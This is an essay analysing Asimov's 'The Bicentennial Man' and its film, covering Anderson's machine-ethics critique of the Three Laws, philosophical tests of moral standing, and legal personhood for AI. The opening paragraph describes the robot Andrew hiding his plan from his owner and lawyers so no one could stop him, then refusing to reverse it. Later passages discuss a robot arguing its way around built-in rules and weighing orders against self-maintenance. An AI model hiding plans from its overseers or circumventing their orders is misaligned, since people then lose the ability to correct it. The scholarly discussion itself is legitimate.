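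Andrew had another defence that he never used. After the court case, Sir said his only further order to Andrew would be "Do as you please," and under the Laws, orders outrank self-preservation. The defence is weak, since Sir was talking about Andrew's work and had been dead for over a century, but at least it is consistent with the ranking of the Laws. Andrew also made sure that nobody could give him a contrary order in time. He hid his plan from Li-hsing and his lawyers because he was sure someone would stop him, and when she told him to change it back, he said the damage was too great.

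### Anderson's case against the Laws

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005), accepts Andrew's reply to Li-hsing and counts it among the "creative ways" he finds to follow the Laws. She works in machine ethics, the study of how machines could follow ethical principles in their own decisions. Anderson argues that Asimov himself rejected the Laws in the novelette, though people who hear about the field often suppose that they supply the principles it needs. She also argues that the Laws are a bad basis for machine ethics whether or not robots have moral standing, which means that their interests count for their own sake.

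The second argument matters because Anderson thinks it would be very hard to establish whether a real machine had moral standing. If a robot has it, as she believes Andrew does, the Laws enslave someone whose interests count. For a robot without it, she draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that animals lack moral standing and that people may use them for human ends. He still condemned cruelty to them, because a person who practises it "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Anderson argues that rules that let people abuse robots likewise make them more likely to abuse each other. Her example is the attack on Andrew, where the two men go on to insult George by calling him "pudgy".

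Kant's reasoning assumes that the animal resembles a human being in some way. He compares a dog that has served its master faithfully to a loyal servant, and concludes that the master should keep it when it is too old to work. Anderson infers that the argument gets stronger as machines look or behave more like people. But it never gives them equal status, and as she reads Kant, people could still make such machines serve human ends if they didn't mistreat them. So this half of her case is an argument against letting people abuse robots, but not against making robots obey. George's proposal would largely satisfy it.

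The insult to George is weak evidence for Kant's claim. The men were bullies before they met Andrew, and one rude word doesn't show that humiliating a robot made them any worse. A story can't settle whether cruelty to machines spreads to people, because that is a question about human psychology.

Anderson concedes a more basic difficulty in a note to the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007). The Laws are instructions to robots and, strictly speaking, she writes, "do not entail any permissions or obligations on humans". She answers that when no other principles govern how people treat robots, it is natural to take the Laws as encouraging a permissive attitude. Her answer fits the novelette well until the World Legislature acts. But if the fault depends on the lack of other principles, people could repair it by adopting laws for themselves, without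 changing the robots' laws. In another note she adds that she doesn't necessarily share Kant's view of animals, or its extension to robots. She claims only that even if robots turn out to lack moral standing, there is a good reason to treat them respectfully.

The concession doesn't justify the Laws if robots do have moral standing. Building unlimited obedience into such a being wrongs it, however kindly others then treat it. Andrew, who wants to be free, is a clear case, and the robot surgeon is a less obvious one. When Andrew asks whether taking orders offends him, the surgeon says that obedience is his pleasure. But his makers designed him to feel that way, so his contentment does little to excuse them. After its trouble with Andrew, U.S. Robots goes further and builds huge central brains, each running up to a thousand bodies by microwave. Paul explains that the body "will have no brain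 to wish anything". This removes the individual servant who might object, but Anderson's question would still apply to the central brain.

The novelette gives good reason to think the Three Laws unfair and incomplete, but it does not support Anderson's stronger claim that Asimov rejected them. Asimov shows that the Laws leave Andrew at the mercy of any stranger. But Andrew never asks anyone to remove them, and George wants only to add laws for human beings. Anderson herself sees something good in Andrew's built-in moral principles, since he behaves far better than most of the people he meets.

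She and Michael Anderson later proposed an alternative in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. They again cite the attack on Andrew as proof that the Laws are unsuitable, although the article, like her earlier paper, wrongly says that the men order him to dismantle himself. Instead of following a fixed ranking, they want a robot to weigh several duties, any of which can override another when more is at stake. They used a learning program to draw a principle from cases that people had already judged, and put it into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Nao weighs the good the medicine would do, the harm of missing it and the patient's right to refuse. The Andersons also imagine a more capable care robot, EthEl, with a duty to maintain herself, who recharges when her batteries run low and nobody needs her. Asimov's ranking puts even the most trivial order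 above a robot's survival. Under a scheme like the Andersons', whether a robot must obey could depend on the reason for the order, and a robot in Andrew's position might be able to refuse two young men who only thought it would be fun to watch.

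## How has Andrew's case been used in arguments about machine personhood?

The complaint that the Three Laws enslave Andrew holds only if he has moral standing. To show that he does, Anderson looks in the novelette for evidence that he meets each of the main criteria philosophers have proposed, mostly in arguments about animals or abortion. She leaves out the novel and the film because both add material to Asimov's story. If Andrew meets the criteria, she argues, people can't justify what the philosopher Peter Singer calls speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species.

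### Anderson's tests of moral standing

The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought a being's moral standing depends on whether it can suffer. He rejected reason and speech as tests, partly because a grown horse or dog does better at both than a newborn baby. Singer agrees. Andrew reasons and talks very well, so suffering is the harder test for him. As evidence that he feels pleasure, Anderson cites his remark that he enjoys carving. For suffering, she cites his question to the judge about slavery and the attack by the two strangers, when he realises that he can't protect himself and "quivered as he lay there". She admits that the case takes "a bit of a stretch". The question to the judge shows that Andrew objects to slavery, but not that it pains him. The quivering is better evidence, but readers know what he felt only because the narrator tells them, and they couldn't learn what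 a real robot felt that way.

Anderson answers such doubts by citing Little Miss, who tells her father that she can't see inside him either. She adds that Andrew reacts to abstract ideas as she and her father do, and asks, "what else counts?" This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, since nobody can be certain of anyone else's feelings. It is weaker against a sceptic who wants only the same grounds that people have for believing in each other's feelings. Little Miss knows that her father has a brain and body like her own. With Andrew she has only his reactions, and a manufacturer could design a robot to produce those. The manufacturer in the novelette plainly didn't do so, since Andrew baffles its own experts, but people could seldom be so sure about a real machine.

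Kant held that only self-conscious beings have moral standing. Anderson finds self-consciousness in Andrew when he tells the robot surgeon that he too is a robot. That line proves little, since a machine could say what it is without understanding the statement. Andrew's long effort to remake himself is stronger evidence, because he needs some conception of himself to guide it. The philosopher Christopher Grau pointed out to Anderson that Kant probably meant more by self-consciousness, including autonomy and the ability to recognise the moral law. Anderson replies in a note to the journal version of her paper that this requirement would also exclude very young children.

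Michael Tooley argued that a being can't have a right unless it is capable of an interest that the right would serve. To have a right to life, for example, it must be capable of wanting to go on living. Anderson says that the judge who freed Andrew used the same criterion, since Andrew understood freedom and wanted it. But under Tooley's principle, as she quotes it, being able to want freedom is necessary for a right to it, not sufficient. The judge treats understanding and wanting freedom as enough, which is a much stronger claim and the one Andrew needs. Tooley's principle does help Andrew in another way, because it depends only on what a being is capable of wanting, so he doesn't lose his right to life when he decides to die.

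Tibor Machan had a stricter standard, under which only moral agents, beings whom others can expect to behave morally, have rights. He thought that only humans qualify. Anderson objects that he confuses having rights with having duties, since young children have rights although nobody holds them to duties. She thinks Andrew would qualify anyway. To be morally responsible, an agent must intend what it does and in some sense be able to do otherwise, and she sees both in Andrew's creative ways of following the Three Laws, such as his argument that the Third Law let him choose death. The weakness of that argument helps her case, because a robot that can argue its way around a rule built into its brain looks more like an agent than one that simply obeys.

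Mary Anne Warren combined most of these ideas in a list of six marks of a person: sentience, emotion, reason, communication, self-awareness and moral agency. She wrote that being genetically human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. Anderson thinks Andrew does poorly only on emotion. She finds one clear display of it, when he whispers "Little Miss" as he dies, and argues that emotion deserves little weight because it so often makes people act badly, as the legislators' antipathy to Andrew does. But she concedes too much, because the joy he expects from freedom and his desperation on the day he wins recognition also look like emotions, and if they count, he has all six marks.

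None of this tells anyone how to recognise a real machine like Andrew, as Anderson repeatedly acknowledges. Whatever a robot did or said about itself, a sceptic could reply that somebody had programmed it that way. She therefore recommends that researchers in machine ethics start with programs that only advise people, such as one she helped design for health-care workers. She argues that a machine that acts on moral principles has to know whether its own interests count, whereas a program that advises humans on how to treat each other doesn't. That makes the adviser easier to program, but it doesn't settle what people owe it, since Andrew would have had the same mind and been owed the same treatment if he had spent his life giving advice.

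### Arguments from the film

The film shows Andrew mostly from the outside, so scholars who argue from it have to rely on what he does and says. In *Reflecting on the Personality of Artificiality*, Kahambing and Deguma (2019) match its scenes to an earlier, 1973 version of Warren's list, which has five traits and does not list emotion separately. They treat Andrew's repair of an old gramophone as evidence of reasoning and his learning to joke as evidence of communication. For consciousness, which they take to mean the capacity to feel pain, they cite his wish to make amends for the broken figurine and his later jealousy over Portia. They also note that he calls himself "one" in his early years, and they connect his first clear "I" with his wish to buy his freedom.

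The gramophone and the jokes fit Warren's traits well. Replacing the figurine doesn't show that Andrew feels pain, because a robot built to please a family might replace what it broke without feeling anything. His jealousy is more convincing, since nobody would design a household robot to be jealous. Kahambing and Deguma get an important scene wrong when they write that Andrew's money buys his freedom. In the film, Richard refuses the money.

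They find the marks of a person in Andrew but doubt that a real machine could have them. They argue that a machine can operate only on the language its programmers give it, so it can't have experiences, freedom or creativity of its own. The film doesn't support this argument, because its premise is that Andrew goes beyond what his makers intended. The argument also relies on an outdated view of programming. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, note that general-purpose AI systems can act in ways that their developers neither programmed nor intended. This doesn't show that such systems experience anything, but the fact that they are programmed isn't enough reason to conclude that they don't.

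Kır, Ünügür and Yılmaz (2025), in *Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, analyze the film under seven themes, including virtue, art, love and justice. Their main conclusion is that becoming human is more than a biological process and depends on social acceptance and ethical values. The film supports the point about biology, since the World Congress turns Andrew down at the first hearing even though he already has humanlike organs. Galatea is also good evidence because, as Kır and colleagues point out, her factory-made personality chip gives her a manner but not real individuality.

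Their own plot summary complicates the conclusion, though. The Congress accepts Andrew only after he makes his body age, so social acceptance itself depends on a biological change. Andrew doesn't seem to share their view either. He asks the Congress only to acknowledge what he already takes to be true, but if acceptance made him human, he wouldn't have been human before the vote.

The film often serves only as an illustration. Robohub's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a person?* (2017) mentions it once, in a picture caption, as an example of science fiction about robot rights. The article is about a proposal in the European Parliament to create a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Parliament was mainly worried about who would pay when a robot that learns for itself causes damage its manufacturer couldn't foresee. Andrew is an odd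 example to use here, since his story is about seeking rights rather than liability for damage.

### Legal persons who aren't human

A legal person is anything, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, and so are temples in India and a river in New Zealand. A legislature could therefore let Andrew own money, sign contracts and go to court without deciding whether he was human. In both the novelette and the film, he also asks to be declared human, which those rights would not require.

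What Andrew would gain from legal personhood depends on the kind of legal person he would become. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, from non-fictional persons, such as human beings. Lawmakers create companies and can dissolve them when it suits them. They only recognise the personhood of human beings, who have a right to life and to freedom from slavery whether or not that suits anyone. A company's status would have secured the money from Andrew's carvings, but not the right to life he asks for in the novelette. It also wouldn't have let the film's Andrew marry Portia. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons* that a company can make contracts and sue but can't be anyone's spouse.

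Andrew would need the kind of legal personhood that human beings have, but he might not have to be human to get it. Lawyers call human beings "natural" persons, and Alexander and colleagues argue that "natural" here contrasts with "conventional", not with "manufactured". They think lawmakers in many countries could recognise a machine as this kind of person without undoing anything fundamental, much as they might if extraterrestrials asked for refuge. Andrew could then have had his life protected and his marriage registered while everyone still called him a robot. He would still have lacked the belonging he wants most, which legal personhood can't give him.

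In *Personhood for Synthetic Beings*, Osborne (2021) proposes a legal test for personhood that wouldn't require machines to become human. To pass, a machine must show intelligence, social ability, self-consciousness and a personality of its own. Osborne borrows the standard for self-consciousness from the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard. The machine must be able to make a plan for its life and care whether the plan succeeds. Andrew fits this almost perfectly, since he spends most of two centuries on one plan. Osborne applies the test only to machines, so that no infant or disabled person can lose legal status by failing it. This avoids the problem that Bentham saw with tests of reason, but it creates a double standard, because machines have to earn the personhood that humans get at birth.

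The double standard is clearest in Osborne's demand for creativity, which he admits seems odd when so many people do uncreative work. He defines creativity broadly enough to include solving a problem in a new way, and cites Iamus, a computer in Spain that composes classical music, and the Painting Fool, a program whose prints have sold. He also reports that researchers in the field apply a stricter standard, looking for skill, appreciation and imagination. Andrew does well on appreciation because he can explain how his pattern suits the grain of the wood.

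In Asimov's story, carving sets Andrew apart from every other robot. Chesterman (2026) observes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that large language models and similar systems now write essays and produce art. Millions of people can use the same model, so creative work no longer singles out one machine as an individual with a claim of its own. It also gives the machine no rights over the work, because the law treats AI systems as unable to hold copyright, according to Alexander and colleagues.

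Osborne's argument about marriage comes closest to the film. He relies on *Loving v. Virginia* and on *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision in which the US Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage. He notes that the Court asked in those cases whether the state had a good enough reason to exclude some people from marriage in general, not whether there was a special right to interracial or same-sex marriage. Osborne would ask the same question about a human and a machine. If opponents replied that such a couple can't have children, he would answer that the Court has never made children a condition of marriage.

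This whole argument depends on the machine already being a person, because the Constitution protects "any person" and the earlier couples were human. If Osborne's test had established that Andrew was a person, he and Portia wouldn't have needed a ruling that he was human. They could have asked the World Congress why an immortal person may not marry, and the chairman's worry about jealousy would have been a weak answer.

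Osborne also argues that a synthetic person must have the right to defend itself, and that a law modelled on Asimov's First Law would deny it equal protection by forbidding it ever to strike back. The attack on Andrew by two strangers in the novelette shows why this right matters. But repealing such a law wouldn't have let Andrew fight back, because the prohibition is built into his brain. Lawmakers would have to regulate how manufacturers build such machines, as well as what the machines may do.

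Voting is a harder right to extend to machines because a human takes nearly two decades to reach voting age, while a factory might turn out synthetic voters in huge numbers. Asimov's legislators never face this problem because Andrew is one of a kind. A real legislature that gave one machine the vote would have to consider the many others that could follow.

### Why lawmakers have held back

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. He considers two kinds of reason for doing it. One is practical, since lawmakers could make a machine liable when it causes harm and no human is clearly at fault. He replies that this would let manufacturers shift liability to their machines. For example, a carmaker could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing.

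Andrew avoids the money problem because he is rich. The novelette also suggests a better solution, where the court frees him but leaves Sir legally responsible for him. Freedom and liability don't have to go together, so the danger of a liability shield is more a reason to write the law carefully than to refuse a being like Andrew any rights.

The other kind of reason is moral, and here Chesterman is closer to Andrew's opponents. He thinks that machines only simulate feelings, and that granting personhood to one because it sounds human would be like giving legal standing to an eloquent parrot. He would reconsider if a machine demonstrably experienced the world, felt obligation and could explain why it acts. Andrew can explain himself, but Chesterman doesn't say what would demonstrate experience. Anderson's sceptic could reject any demonstration, and Little Miss would ask Chesterman how he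 knows that other people meet the standard.

Courts have already faced similar questions about animals. When campaigners asked New York judges to release two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, the judges acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused to treat them as persons, because chimpanzees can't take on duties in return for rights. Critics objected, as Anderson does to Machan, that infants can't either. Andrew would have a better case than the chimpanzees, since he accepts duties and fulfils them.

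Alexander and colleagues try to avoid the dispute about feelings by asking which classification would keep the law consistent. They think the law should continue to treat the AI systems of 2025 as objects, with courts tracing any harm to a manufacturer, owner or user. They expect this to stop working if robots become very humanlike, because people may want to marry their robots, leave them money or set them free, and nobody can do those things with an object. They tentatively favour giving such machines the kind of personhood that human beings have. They warn against intermediate statuses, citing slavery, under which the law treated people as persons for some purposes and as property for others. The novelette supports this warning, because Andrew's partial freedom leaves him at the mercy of strangers.

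Legal personhood for AI would probably have to come from legislators. Novelli and colleagues conclude from past cases that courts are unlikely to grant it on their own, and that European Union rules on matters such as liability and data protection tend to work against it. They think recognition is unlikely until AI systems have filled social roles and exercised rights in practice for a long time. Andrew roughly follows this path in the novelette, running a team of scientists on the Moon before he asks the World Legislature to call him a man. His early victory in court is less realistic. Utah already has a 2024 statute, cited by Alexander and colleagues, under which AI systems are not persons. A judge there would have to take it into account, even if Andrew's plea for freedom moved them as much as it moved Asimov's judge.
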